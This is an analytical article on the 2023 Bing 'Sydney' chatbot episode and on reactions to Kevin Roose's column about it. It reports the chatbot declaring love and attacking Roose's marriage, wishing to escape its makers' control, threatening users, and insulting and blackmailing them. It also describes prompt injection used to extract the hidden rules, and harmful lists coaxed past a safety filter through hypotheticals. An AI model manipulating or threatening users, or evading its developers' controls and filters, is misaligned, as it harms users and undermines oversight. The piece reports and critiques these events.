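# Reactions to Kevin Roose's 2023 column on Bing's "Sydney" chatbot

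## What did Kevin Roose publish about Bing's chatbot?

On 16 February 2023 the *New York Times* ran a column by technology writer Kevin Roose about his two-hour conversation with the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot said its name was Sydney, listed destructive things it might do if it had no rules, and repeatedly told Roose that it loved him. Other people had strange or hostile exchanges with the same product that month, but Roose's became the best known. Some readers have since credited him with exposing a product that Microsoft released too early, while others have said that he provoked the behaviour, sensationalised it, or mistook a text predictor for a person.

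On 7 February, Microsoft (2023) announced a redesign of its Bing search engine under the slogan "your copilot for the web". The redesign included the chatbot, Bing Chat, which ran on a large language model from OpenAI, the company that had released ChatGPT the previous November. Developers train such a model on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. For example, it learns to finish the sentence "instead of turning left, she turned ___", an illustration from OpenAI that Mollman (2023) quoted in the *Fortune* article *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*. Human reviewers then refine the model according to written guidelines, so that it acts as an assistant. Microsoft would not at first confirm which model it was using. The Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien, in *Is Bing too belligerent?*, reported that it was GPT-3.5, the technology behind ChatGPT, but Microsoft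 later confirmed that Bing Chat had been using GPT-4 before OpenAI released that model to the public.

According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the system sent the model each user's message along with the recent conversation history, the top search results and a set of hidden instructions. Microsoft wrote these instructions to steer the model's behaviour and called them the metaprompt, though others call them a system prompt. Separate programs scanned the output for harmful content and could withdraw it, which is probably why several messages in this story appeared on a user's screen and then vanished. Because the model received the recent conversation and search results, earlier messages shaped its later replies, and it could draw on news stories and tweets about itself.

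A "persona" is a consistent character that a model's replies present. Bing Chat's hidden instructions described one persona, and Roose reported encountering a second.

### The column

Roose's first review, published in the week of the launch, was enthusiastic. Its headline, as listed by beSpacific, was "Bing (Yes, Bing) Just Made Search Interesting Again". Roose wrote that he was making Bing his default search engine and that Google, in a line Newser quoted, "is going to have to fight to get me back".

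Roose's endorsement of Bing lasted about a week. A conversation with the chatbot on the evening of Tuesday 14 February changed his mind, and two days later he withdrew the endorsement in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). He wrote that he was still "fascinated and impressed" by the technology, but that the chatbot in its current form was "not ready for human contact", or that perhaps humans were not ready for it.

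Roose mainly claimed that Bing Chat had a kind of split personality. He likened "Search Bing", the persona that he and most other journalists had met in early tests, to a cheerful but erratic reference librarian, useful for summarising news or planning a holiday even when it got details wrong. "Sydney" emerged in long conversations when the user turned from searches to personal topics. Roose compared it to a "moody, manic-depressive teenager" trapped inside a second-rate search engine.

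Roose's evidence came from a conversation in two parts, each roughly an hour long. In the first, he brought up the "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that holds repressed, dark desires, and asked the chatbot about its own. After some prodding, it replied that if it had a shadow self, that self would be tired of its rules and of the Bing team's control, and would want to be free, powerful and alive. Roose asked what it would do if it indulged such desires, and it listed hacking into computers and spreading propaganda and misinformation. It also wrote a more extreme list, which included engineering a deadly virus and obtaining nuclear access codes, but a generic error message replaced that list almost immediately.

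In the second hour, the subject changed to love. The chatbot offered to tell Roose a secret, then said that it was really Sydney, "a chat mode of OpenAI Codex", and that it was in love with him. (Codex was OpenAI's code-writing model, which does not match Microsoft's account of what Bing Chat ran on.) Roose answered that he was happily married and had just had a Valentine's Day dinner with his spouse. The chatbot replied that the dinner had been boring and that the couple did not love each other. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice without mentioning romance, but a couple of messages later it was again saying that it wanted his love.

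Roose's conclusion was narrower than the headline and more speculative. He no longer thought that factual errors were the biggest problem with such models. His new fear was that chatbots would work out how to sway the people who use them, at times talking them into doing harm, and might one day be able to commit dangerous acts themselves. The transcript at least shows the chatbot producing the kind of text that might influence a reader, but nothing in the conversation tests whether it could eventually carry out such acts itself.

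### What Roose conceded

The column also contains a good many qualifications, and any fair judgement of it has to start from them. Roose put three in a block before he described the conversation:

- He had "pushed Bing's A.I. out of its comfort zone", in ways he thought might test the limits of what it was allowed to say. Those limits, he added, would shift as the companies changed their models in response to feedback.
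- Most users would probably turn to Bing for simpler things, such as homework and online shopping, and would not spend more than two hours on existential questions with it.
- Microsoft and OpenAI knew that people might misuse the technology, and had limited the first release for that reason.

Roose included other caveats throughout the column. Straight after the hacking and propaganda passage, he noted in brackets that the chatbot could not do any of these things and could "only talk about them". Near the end he wrote that "in the light of day" he knew Sydney was not sentient, and that such models "make up emotions where none really exist". He said he understood that developers build them to predict the next words in a sequence, and recalled rolling his eyes at Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had claimed in 2022 that one of the company's models was sentient. He still wrote about Sydney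 as if it had moods, and some of his critics' objections are based on this.

Roose himself offered the explanation that sceptics would later press on him. He suggested that the model might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or that his own questions about dark fantasies may have made an unhinged reply more likely. He did not choose between the two, and thought that nobody might ever know. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose the day after the conversation that he did not know why the chatbot had confessed its love, but suspected that the length and range of the chat had contributed. He called the exchange "part of the learning process".

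The *Times* published the transcript alongside the column, so readers could check the column against it. The transcript is complete except for some links that the newspaper removed for clarity. But where the safety filter deleted a message, the transcript has only a short summary in square brackets. Those summaries are the main evidence for the most alarming items, the virus and the nuclear codes.

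### The other encounters

When Roose talked with Bing Chat, its code name, Sydney, and its tendency to turn hostile were already public knowledge. Microsoft had used the name for an earlier prototype that it tested in India. In November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that this prototype was misbehaving and posted what purported to be a hostile exchange with it. The press didn't report on the post until about a week after Roose's column.

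Within two days of the February launch, Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the new chatbot to print its hidden instructions. He used a prompt injection, which is text that the model treats as a command overriding its developers' instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted extracts on 9 February. They included a rule against disclosing "the internal alias 'Sydney'" and another requiring the model to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". The chatbot used the same three words when Roose asked to see the rules. Microsoft confirmed to *The Verge* on 14 February that the rules were genuine, Tom Warren reported in *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*. Roose acknowledged that the name was already public, telling the chatbot "It's been widely reported!" a few lines into their conversation.

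Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, also extracted the rules and posted them on Twitter. Five days later he asked Bing Chat what it knew about him. It correctly listed public details of his life and then called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. Von Hagen's 14 February tweet about the exchange, which the website My Modern Met collected, also quotes the chatbot as saying "My rules are more important than not harming you".

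By then, another exchange was already circulating, in which a user had asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the film was not out yet, argued that the year was 2022, and told the user "You have not been a good user". Pringle (2023) reported on the complaints for *Fortune* on the afternoon of 14 February, in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*, and Roose's conversation began that night.

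Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, had the experience closest to Roose's, within a day or so of it. His essay came out before Roose's column, which quotes it. Like Roose, he spent about two hours with Sydney and used a hypothetical to get round its rules. He had the chatbot imagine an AI that was its opposite, which it named Venom, and describe how Venom might punish Kevin Liu. In another exchange it told Thompson that he was not a good person and that it would block him. Thompson was delighted, and called it "the most surprising and mind-blowing computer experience of my life". He wanted to buy "Sydney unleashed", while Roose thought the product was unfit for release. Both denied that the chatbot was sentient.

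O'Brien also talked to the chatbot before Roose's column appeared, though the Associated Press didn't publish his article until 17 February. On Wednesday 15 February the chatbot accused him of lying about its past mistakes. In what seems to be the same long conversation, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s, and insulted his height, face and teeth.

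Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording on 16 February, the day of the column, in which the chatbot wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" before the message vanished. In another tweet that day he described Sydney threatening to kill him "for exposing its plans to @kevinroose". At least one of his exchanges therefore drew on Roose's conversation, which makes it weak evidence of how Bing Chat behaved when nobody had mentioned Sydney's reputation. The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to von Hagen's and O'Brien's exchanges, which centred on earlier publicity about the chatbot. The *Avatar* quarrel doesn't have this problem because it began with a question about cinema times.

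### Microsoft's limit on conversation length

According to GeekWire, Microsoft first publicly explained the chatbot's problems on the Wednesday night, and Roose's column appeared the next morning. In that explanation, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft reported that users had given 71 per cent of the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, but that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The company said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft thought most users would not run into this because it took "a lot of prompting".

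On Friday 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing chats to five turns per session and fifty per day, with a turn being one message from the user and one reply. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) confirms the date. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about one per cent of conversations ran to fifty or more messages. Under the five-turn limit, Roose's session would have ended at "Can you show me your rules?", ten messages before he mentioned Jung.

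The order of events only partly supports the idea that the column caused the change. Scott had told Roose on the Wednesday that Microsoft might experiment with shorter conversations, and the company attributed the cap to user feedback in general. The cap also didn't address every problem people had reported. O'Brien found the chatbot turning defensive after only a handful of questions, and the *Avatar* argument started almost as soon as the chatbot had given its first wrong answer. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, nonetheless described the incidents to NPR as "literally a handful of examples" among what were by then a million testers (WHYY, *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, 2023).

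Many users wanted the longer conversations back. Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per session and sixty per day, then kept increasing them. Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* reports that Microsoft tested a limit of twenty turns per session in mid-March, later made it permanent, and raised the limits to thirty turns per session and three hundred per day on 1 June 2023.

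## Did the column expose an unready product, or did Roose provoke what he reported?

The best-known praise for Roose's conversation came from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who called it "exactly the sort of conversation we need to be having" and said he was glad it was "happening out in the open". Scott told Roose this the day before the column appeared, so he was talking about the conversation, not the column. He also had an obvious interest in describing an embarrassing failure as a normal part of testing.

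Clear praise for the column itself is harder to find, because most people were reacting to the chatbot. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wrote in the *Daily Maverick* that it had been "terrifying early adopters with death threats" and called the launch an own goal for Microsoft (Walsh, 2023). Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR that this was "not a responsible way to release a product", as WHYY reported. Both were criticising Microsoft, not praising Roose. The novelist Mary Gaitskill had felt "somewhat repelled" by the idea of conversing with a chatbot until she came across Roose's transcript, but it caught her attention because Sydney had departed so far from the usual helpful manner. The comedian John Oliver did compliment Roose, though the show notes of Probably Science (2023), a podcast on which Roose appeared, describe the compliments as "backhanded".

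Mike Solana's *It's a chat bot, Kevin*, which Pirate Wires published on 20 February 2023, is a long attack on the column. But Solana conceded that the conversation "does at least appear to be authentic and complete", while most of the popular Sydney screenshots were "crudely cut, impossible to corroborate, or both". This counts in Roose's favour, because anyone who suspects him of manipulating the chatbot can read the messages he sent it.

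### Could Microsoft have found the problem earlier?

Scott also told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, similarly told NPR that Microsoft had not expected hours-long conversations that veered into personal territory, and that a company has to test with customers to find such cases.

Some customers had run into problems with Sydney before Roose did. Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) reports Gupta's claim that Sydney "became rude" after being compared with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta talked of reporting it, the chatbot allegedly replied that no one would listen, and said: "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." *Fortune* could not confirm that the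 replies were authentic. Microsoft didn't comment on the exchange, but said that it had begun the Indian tests in late 2020 with a chat feature based on "earlier models", so Gupta and Roose may not have been talking to the same model.

At least one other user urged Microsoft, in a forum post, to remove the bot or fix it completely (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to a post of 5 December 2022 that described the same mixture of gaslighting and emoticons (Marcus, 2023, *What did they know, and when did they know it?*). The Microsoft representative who answered on the forum seemed baffled and asked whether the post was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, tweeted on 19 February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback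 of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

Gupta's complaint doesn't strictly contradict Scott's view that companies need trials with real users to find such failures, since it came from one. But if the exchange is genuine, Microsoft did not need the February launch, or Roose, to learn that Sydney could become hostile to users. The complaint describes hostility but nothing like a declaration of love. Gupta had also provoked the chatbot, swearing at it and threatening it as the argument went on, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

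A warning from OpenAI is better evidence against "impossible". Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had cautioned Microsoft against putting GPT-4 into Bing without further training. According to the *Journal*'s sources, OpenAI said reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. So people who had worked on the model expected roughly this kind of trouble, even if nobody predicted the details.

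Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had written that its teams studied the technology's potential harms before release. Matsakis thought executives could be forgiven for overlooking a few forum posts, but not for forgetting that chatbots tend to go wrong when users provoke them. Microsoft had learned this in 2016, when it had to withdraw Tay, a Twitter chatbot that soon posted racist messages. A simpler objection to Scott's remark is that Roose used no special technique or equipment. He typed questions for two hours, and Microsoft could have paid its own staff to do the same.

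### How much did the column change?

A year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, Roose called the column "probably the most consequential thing I'll ever write". He mentioned the news coverage, references in congressional hearings and a craft beer named Sydney Loves Kevin. He also claimed that the column had altered the course of AI development. He wrote that, after it ran, Microsoft gave Bing "a lobotomy", and other companies locked down their chatbots and "stripped out anything resembling a strong personality". He had heard that engineers at one company had made "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" their top priority for a coming release.

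The part about Congress is right, since the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited the conversation in Senate testimony in July 2023. The claim about Microsoft is harder to settle, because the company was considering shorter conversations before the column ran, and Fortune (2023) attributed the restrictions to "reports of Bing's odd behavior" in general. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reports that Microsoft also stopped the chatbot from discussing itself. That rule fits Roose's conversation, since he had spent most of his first hour asking about the chatbot's rules and wishes, but it fits several other reported encounters equally well.

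Roose's evidence about the rest of the industry is thin. He named neither the company nor the engineers in his anecdote, and his own article offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the column. AI companies sell to corporate clients who won't tolerate outbursts, he wrote, and they fear regulators, bad press and lawsuits. Those pressures would probably have produced bland chatbots anyway, though Microsoft's embarrassment on the front page of the *New York Times* may have made it happen sooner.

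Other people deserve most of the credit for discovering the problem. According to the timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024), Benj Edwards of *Ars Technica* reported on the leaked instructions on 10 February and on the chatbot's erratic behaviour on 14 February. Willison published his own round-up of the misbehaviour on 15 February, and Roose's column appeared the next day. In *AI #1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) wrote that Marvin von Hagen's exchange "could be said to have started it all". Roose didn't claim to have been first. He told the podcast host Derek Thompson that he began testing the chatbot's limits because he had seen other users' screenshots.

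Roose added a long, complete example and a very large audience. Solana counted 4.2 million impressions for Roose's tweet about the conversation by 20 February.

Some users objected to the restrictions, and within days they were calling them a "lobotomy", a year before Roose used the word. Tangermann's *Microsoft Has "Lobotomized" Its Rebellious Bing AI* quoted a Reddit user who said that "of course MS lobotomized her" after the bad press. Some missed Sydney's character, and others missed a useful tool. Jacob Aron, a news editor at *New Scientist*, complained that Microsoft had "restricted it to the point of being useless", and a developer said the limits made it hard to work through complex coding problems.

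The restrictions also did not make Bing more accurate. When Tangermann's publication, *Futurism*, asked whether the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of an exoplanet, Bing still wrongly said yes. Calling the restrictions a "lobotomy" was an exaggeration, as some users could still bring back the Sydney persona with specially written prompts.

Roose came to share some of this disappointment. He still thought Microsoft was right to pull Sydney back, but he regretted that his experience had "fueled such an intense backlash" and helped persuade companies that only dull chatbots were safe.

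### The charge of provocation

Solana made the harshest case that Roose provoked what he reported. He called the column "dishonest in its framing and execution", and argued that Roose wanted a frightening story about a robot and kept prompting until he got one. In Solana's view, "Bing worked." His best evidence that Roose was "making scary faces in a mirror" is that the chatbot echoed him. When Roose wrote that it wasn't fair for Microsoft's staff to hide their names from the chatbot, it agreed in almost the same words.

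Solana's technical explanation is much weaker. He described the chatbot as searching the web for scary stories and summarising what it found, or "googling itself". Bing Chat did run searches, and the chatbot's definition of the shadow self cites search results. But a language model can write a monologue about wanting to be free without looking anything up, because it composes new text from patterns it learned in training. Solana also complained that Roose's tweets, his introduction to the transcript and the conversation itself never explained how the system worked. That is a fair criticism of those three, but the column does explain that such models predict the next words in a sequence.

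The writer Dan Sinker, whom Willison quoted on 20 February, compared long chats with Bing to "a hall of mirrors", and said that asking a bot to imagine not being a bot would get weird results "because that's a weird request". Sinker didn't name Roose in that passage, though the description fits. A later polemic, Defector's *If Kevin Roose Was ChatGPT With A Spray-On Beard, Could Anyone Tell?*, called the column the most cringeworthy technology coverage its writer had seen up to that point. It also claimed that Roose believed Bing had fallen in love with him, which the column contradicts.

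The most careful account of how Roose's messages shaped the chatbot's replies is Sean McGregor's *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023), published on the blog of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI. McGregor went through the transcript and compared the chatbot to an improvising actor who follows the "Yes, and" rule, accepting whatever a partner has just established and adding to it. Microsoft's hidden instructions described a positive, helpful character. Roose then introduced a dark hidden self, which in McGregor's words "made it Sydney noir", and the model had to continue a text that contained both.

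McGregor used the same idea to explain why the chatbot stopped following its hidden instructions. An instruction is one more piece of text that influences the model's output, and later text can outweigh it. To demonstrate, he told ChatGPT never to reply with the phrase "two bits", and it agreed. He then typed "Shave and a haircut…", the start of an old musical joke that ends with those words, and ChatGPT completed it.

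McGregor presumed that when a stock refusal replaced a deleted message, the refusal became part of the conversation the model had to continue. If so, the model would for a while have written as a character who didn't want to discuss the subject, until further messages from Roose weakened the effect. This would explain why the chatbot said it felt uncomfortable without assuming that it felt anything.

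McGregor simplified in at least two places. He wrote that the chatbot will "always select the most likely next output", but chatbots usually choose among several likely continuations with some randomness, so the same message can get different replies. He also described the model as an imitator of internet text and left out the later fine-tuning by human reviewers, which is supposed to stop an assistant from going along with whatever a user says. Sydney was inevitable if a chatbot can only answer "Yes, and", but if training can change how it responds to a strange premise, then Microsoft released a model that needed more training, as OpenAI had reportedly warned.

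There is another problem with McGregor's claim that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of human speech can explain every reply. Together, these could explain almost any reply, including a polite refusal to discuss Jung. But McGregor was not trying to blame Roose. He called Roose's messages "innocent enough" and argued that people should treat a chatbot's output as intended by whichever company is responsible for moderating it.

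### What happened in the conversation

Roose sent 61 messages, and the first 14 produced little to worry about. The chatbot said it felt good about its rules and didn't want to change any of them. It named harmful requests as a source of stress, but only after Roose asked twice about anxiety and stress.

Roose introduced the shadow self in the fifteenth message. The chatbot first replied that it didn't think it had anything to repress and was "just a chat mode", then speculated that it might have a shadow self. Roose suggested what such a self might wish for, including a change to its rules, and asked the chatbot to be "as unfiltered as possible". Before its speech about wanting to be free and alive, the chatbot wrote: "Please remember that this is not the real me. This is just an experiment." In the column, Roose includes the speech and says that the chatbot was describing what a shadow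 self would think, but he leaves out that disclaimer.

Roose then asked the chatbot to list destructive acts. The filter deleted the first list, and the chatbot asked to change the subject. Roose rephrased the question as a hypothetical and assured the chatbot that answering would break no rules. This time the list stayed on the screen. He asked for something "darker, and even more extreme", and the filter intervened again. The chatbot again asked to change the subject. Roose asked it "as a friend, to keep going", and it called him "pushy or manipulative" and told him to stop. He asked it to stay a little longer, and it told him to leave it alone and end the conversation. In the column, Roose reduced all this to the chatbot "pushing back when it grew uncomfortable".

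The critics are right that Roose provoked the dark fantasies. He asked for them, supplied the fictional frame and carried on after the chatbot asked him four times to stop or change the subject. He also provided some of the science fiction. He suggested that the chatbot's makers were "probably scared that you'll become too powerful and betray them", and it repeated this nearly word for word. Still, his methods were ordinary. A filter had just blocked one list of harmful acts, and he got another past it with a friendly tone and the word "hypothetical". A product with good safeguards should have resisted for longer.

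Roose wrote in the column that the chatbot's declaration of love came "out of nowhere", which isn't accurate. The chatbot had ended a message by asking whether he believed, trusted and liked it, and he replied "i trust you and i like you!" It called him one of its favourite users and asked whether it could tell him a secret. Roose said yes, and asked for "something you've never told anyone". Two replies later it said that it loved him. He had also been calling himself its friend for some time, and had told it that vulnerability was "the key to forming relationships". But he had said nothing romantic, and the chatbot was the first to bring up liking, trust and secrets. A reader could have expected some sort of confession, but hardly that the chatbot would keep attacking his marriage.

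Roose didn't try to get away from the subject at once. His next five messages were all about Sydney's secret or its love, and included the question "why are you in love with me?" After that he tried to change the subject five times:

- He asked about its new responsibilities at Bing, and it answered that it hated them and cared only about him.
- He said that he was getting uncomfortable and asked for another topic. It apologised, then proposed talking about "us".
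- He suggested movies, and it wanted to watch romantic ones with him.
- He asked about programming languages. It listed Python, C++ and Java, and then regretted not knowing "the language of love".
- He asked it to return to search mode and help him buy a rake, which it did.

These turns are the strongest evidence for Roose, and the improv comparison explains them poorly. An actor who accepts every premise would have accepted that Roose was happily married, but the chatbot contradicted him. McGregor acknowledged that it kept returning to love even when Roose tried to change the subject, and suggested that the earlier conversation had primed it to get stuck.

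Ben Schmidt, the data specialist who had spotted Gupta's complaint, gave a fuller explanation in *You've never talked to a language model* (2023). He argued that the model is continuing a story, and once its character has declared love for Roose it "has to commit to the infatuation". The length of the replies probably made this worse. Roose wrote a line or two at a time and got back several paragraphs about love, which became part of the text the model had to continue. By the time he mentioned movies, the chatbot's declarations far outweighed anything he had said.

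The rake exchange does less than the column suggests to show that Sydney returned to love unprompted. Roose wrote that Sydney "still wouldn't drop its previous quest", and NPR told the story the same way. But after the gardening advice, Roose thanked the chatbot by the name Sydney. It asked, with a heart-eyed emoji, whether he wanted to talk about something else, and he answered "no, but i get the feeling you do." Only after that invitation did it write that it wanted to love him and be loved. Roose's failed attempts to change the subject to movies and programming languages are stronger evidence, because neither question gave the chatbot any reason to talk about love.

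The transcript therefore supports the critics on the first hour and Roose on most of the second. He can't fairly present the violent fantasies as something the chatbot volunteered, and he should have told readers of the column how warmly he had encouraged it before it declared its love. But the critics have no good explanation for the chatbot's persistence. Provocation may explain how the subject of love came up, yet the search assistant kept telling Roose he didn't love his spouse after he had said he was uncomfortable and asked to change the subject, so it wasn't ready for release.

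## Did Roose treat a text predictor as a person?

Critics who say that Roose treated a text predictor as a person may mean that he believed the chatbot had a mind. They may instead mean that he knew better but wrote in a way that led his readers to believe it did. Or they may mean that he blamed Sydney, and so drew attention away from the companies that had built a search assistant to talk like a person. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

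### What Roose believed

The bluntest accusations come from the website Defector. In 2024 it called Roose the guy who thought that Bing "secretly identified as 'Sydney,'" had fallen in love with him and wanted him to leave his wife. Albert Burneko mentioned the column again in Defector's 2025 *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose*, but only in passing, as the time Roose told *Times* readers that a search engine was "trying to steal me away from my wife". Burneko's main complaint is that Roose sides with whichever powerful people he expects to win.

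The 2024 version is wrong about Roose's beliefs, since he wrote that he knew Sydney was not sentient. The 2025 version is a fair paraphrase of what he told his readers, since he did write that the chatbot tried to convince him to leave his wife. His description goes a little further than the transcript. The chatbot insisted that he was not happily married, that he loved it and that he needed to be with it, but it never told him to leave his wife. Roose reasonably inferred that part, and a year later his article ran under a headline in which the chatbot "told me to leave my wife".

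In February 2023, James Vincent compared chatbots to a mirror in The Verge's *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing*. Psychologists use the mirror test to find out whether an animal recognises its own reflection or takes it for another animal. In Vincent's version, the chatbot reflects the human writing in its training data, including stories about intelligent machines. He acknowledged that Roose and Ben Thompson had denied that Sydney was sentient, but he found their denials ambiguous and thought that "they want to believe".

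Vincent's quotation makes Roose's denial look weaker than it was. Vincent joined "I know that Sydney is not sentient" to Roose's "foreboding feeling that AI had crossed a threshold" by inserting "[but]". In the column, several sentences separate the two, and in them Roose explains that such models guess at appropriate answers and make up emotions. Vincent also grouped Roose with Thompson, who used female pronouns for Sydney, although Roose consistently used "it". However, Roose did choose to end the column on the foreboding.

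Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) examined how Roose addressed the chatbot. In their reading, he "consistently treats the chatbot as a person rather than a machine". His transcript is the first of several case studies in their paper, *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, which applies literary close reading to chatbot conversations. They look at the role in which each message casts the chatbot or the user, and leave aside how the software works internally. They call the pattern they find "affirmative narration": the chatbot accepts whatever the user offers, builds on it, and keeps the exchange going with a "masterplot", a familiar story template such as the machine that turns on its makers.

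Much in the transcript supports the claim that Roose treated the chatbot as a person. He asked it how it felt about its rules. When it claimed to chat with Microsoft and OpenAI staff called Alice, Bob and Carol, which are stock names in textbook examples, he asked for their surnames and the funniest things they had talked about. But he did not treat it as a person consistently. He then objected that he couldn't find the names on the companies' websites. He also asked which line of a reply had "triggered a safety override", and told the chatbot that he liked it "as a chatbot".

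Roine and colleagues also write that Roose broke the cycle by addressing the chatbot as a tool, when he asked it to switch to search mode and help him buy a rake. But his earlier question about programming languages suited a tool just as well, and it hadn't broken the cycle. They don't mention that the love talk came back after he had thanked the chatbot as "Sydney", which would have supported their argument that the form of address matters. The chatbot also told Roose that his Valentine's dinner had been boring, which fits badly with the idea that a chatbot validates the user "at every stage".

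Talking to a chatbot as if it were a person doesn't prove that Roose thought it was one. Anyone who wants to know how a product handles personal questions has to ask it some. Roine and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether Roose felt he was playing a role. They borrow the word "bleed" from live action role-playing, where it describes feelings from the game that spill over into a player's ordinary life. The word seems to fit Roose, who had trouble sleeping after the conversation even though he didn't think the program was sentient.

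People have reacted this way to much simpler software. Between 1964 and 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum developed ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating users' keywords back to them or asking generic questions. He was surprised to find that short exposures to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to attribute thoughts and feelings to software that talks is now called the ELIZA effect. Knowing how the software works doesn't fully prevent this reaction. The Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien, whom Bing's chatbot had compared to Hitler, knew that it couldn't think or feel, but he told NPR that understanding the basics "doesn't mean you don't become deeply unsettled".

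### What his wording implied

Roose's verbs are harder to defend than his beliefs. He wrote that Bing "revealed a kind of split personality" and that it "confessed" what it would do to satisfy its shadow self. Both verbs imply that Bing had something to reveal, whereas writing that a chatbot "said" it was in love only reports its output. He also wrote that Bing pushed back "when it grew uncomfortable", which states a feeling as fact.

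Roose also used the name Sydney for two different things. Near the top of the column it means "the A.I. that has been built into Bing". A few paragraphs later it means one of two personas the AI can present. The difference matters because, if Sydney is the whole system, the lovesick character is the real AI and the cheerful search assistant is a mask.

The presentation of the transcript was worse. According to The Verge, its headline originally began "Bing's AI Chat Reveals Its Feelings", and the *Times* later removed the part about feelings. Roose may not have written the headline, but the introduction is in his own voice. It says the chatbot "identifies not as Bing but as Sydney", which Defector's jibe repeated almost word for word, and refers to "its secret desire to be human". The column says that Sydney wasn't sentient, but the introduction doesn't, so anyone who went straight to the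 transcript missed that statement.

Some readers began to wonder whether Sydney was sentient. After reading the conversation, the novelist Mary Gaitskill asked in an essay whether Sydney might be "already real, with genuine feelings", and trapped in a chatbot. The law professor Michael Dorf (2023) began a discussion of AI and sentience in *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal* with the column and the "deeply disturbing transcript". The Next Big Idea Club, introducing a podcast, said that Sydney was not sentient but reported that the transcript had left many people asking whether it was.

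This is weak evidence that Roose misled anyone. Gaitskill only wondered whether the chatbot was sentient, and she took the idea of a sentient AI from Blake Lemoine, whose credulity Roose had mocked. Readers would also have wondered about a chatbot that writes "I want to be alive" under even a dry headline.

Other experts were already complaining about how journalists wrote about AI. According to VentureBeat, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tweeted "Journalists: please stop anthropomorphizing these systems!" in response to a *Washington Post* article about Bing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had published a list of 18 common pitfalls in AI journalism in 2022. *Decoding the Hype About AI* (Angwin, 2023) explains that pictures of robots came near the top because they wrongly imply that AI can act as an agent in the real world. Neither criticism was aimed at Roose's column, though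 "grew uncomfortable" is surely the kind of wording Mitchell had in mind.

In a 2024 article that Defector quoted at length, Roose denied that chatbots had minds and then described them as if they did, as he had in the Sydney column a year earlier. He noted that OpenAI's employees knew they were "not talking to a sentient being", and then credited a new generation of chatbots with "playful intelligence" and "basic emotional intuition".

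### Emily Bender and the octopus

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, was more concerned with why anyone would build a chatbot that talked like this. In a profile of her for *New York* magazine, Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, used Roose's conversation as an example and quoted the chatbot's lines about hacking any system and manipulating any user. (Weil presented these as answers to emotional questions about its dark side. Roose had in fact asked what it could do if it had no rules.)

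Bender said people could respond in two ways. They can react as if there were "an agent in there with ill will" and conclude that it is dangerous, which she called "the Terminator fantasy version". Or they can notice that the technology "really encourages people to interpret it" as if it contained an agent with thoughts and ideas. On the second response, Weil asked why a company would want its users to believe that a bot has intentions. Bender summarized her view by saying that we have learned to make machines that "mindlessly generate text" but "haven't learned how to stop imagining the mind behind it".

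Her view rests on a distinction between the form of language and its meaning, which she and Alexander Koller illustrated with a thought experiment in 2020. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps into the cable. It can't see the islands and starts out knowing no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will answer A. It begins replying in B's place, and A doesn't notice. Then A says an angry bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help, and A discovers the fraud.

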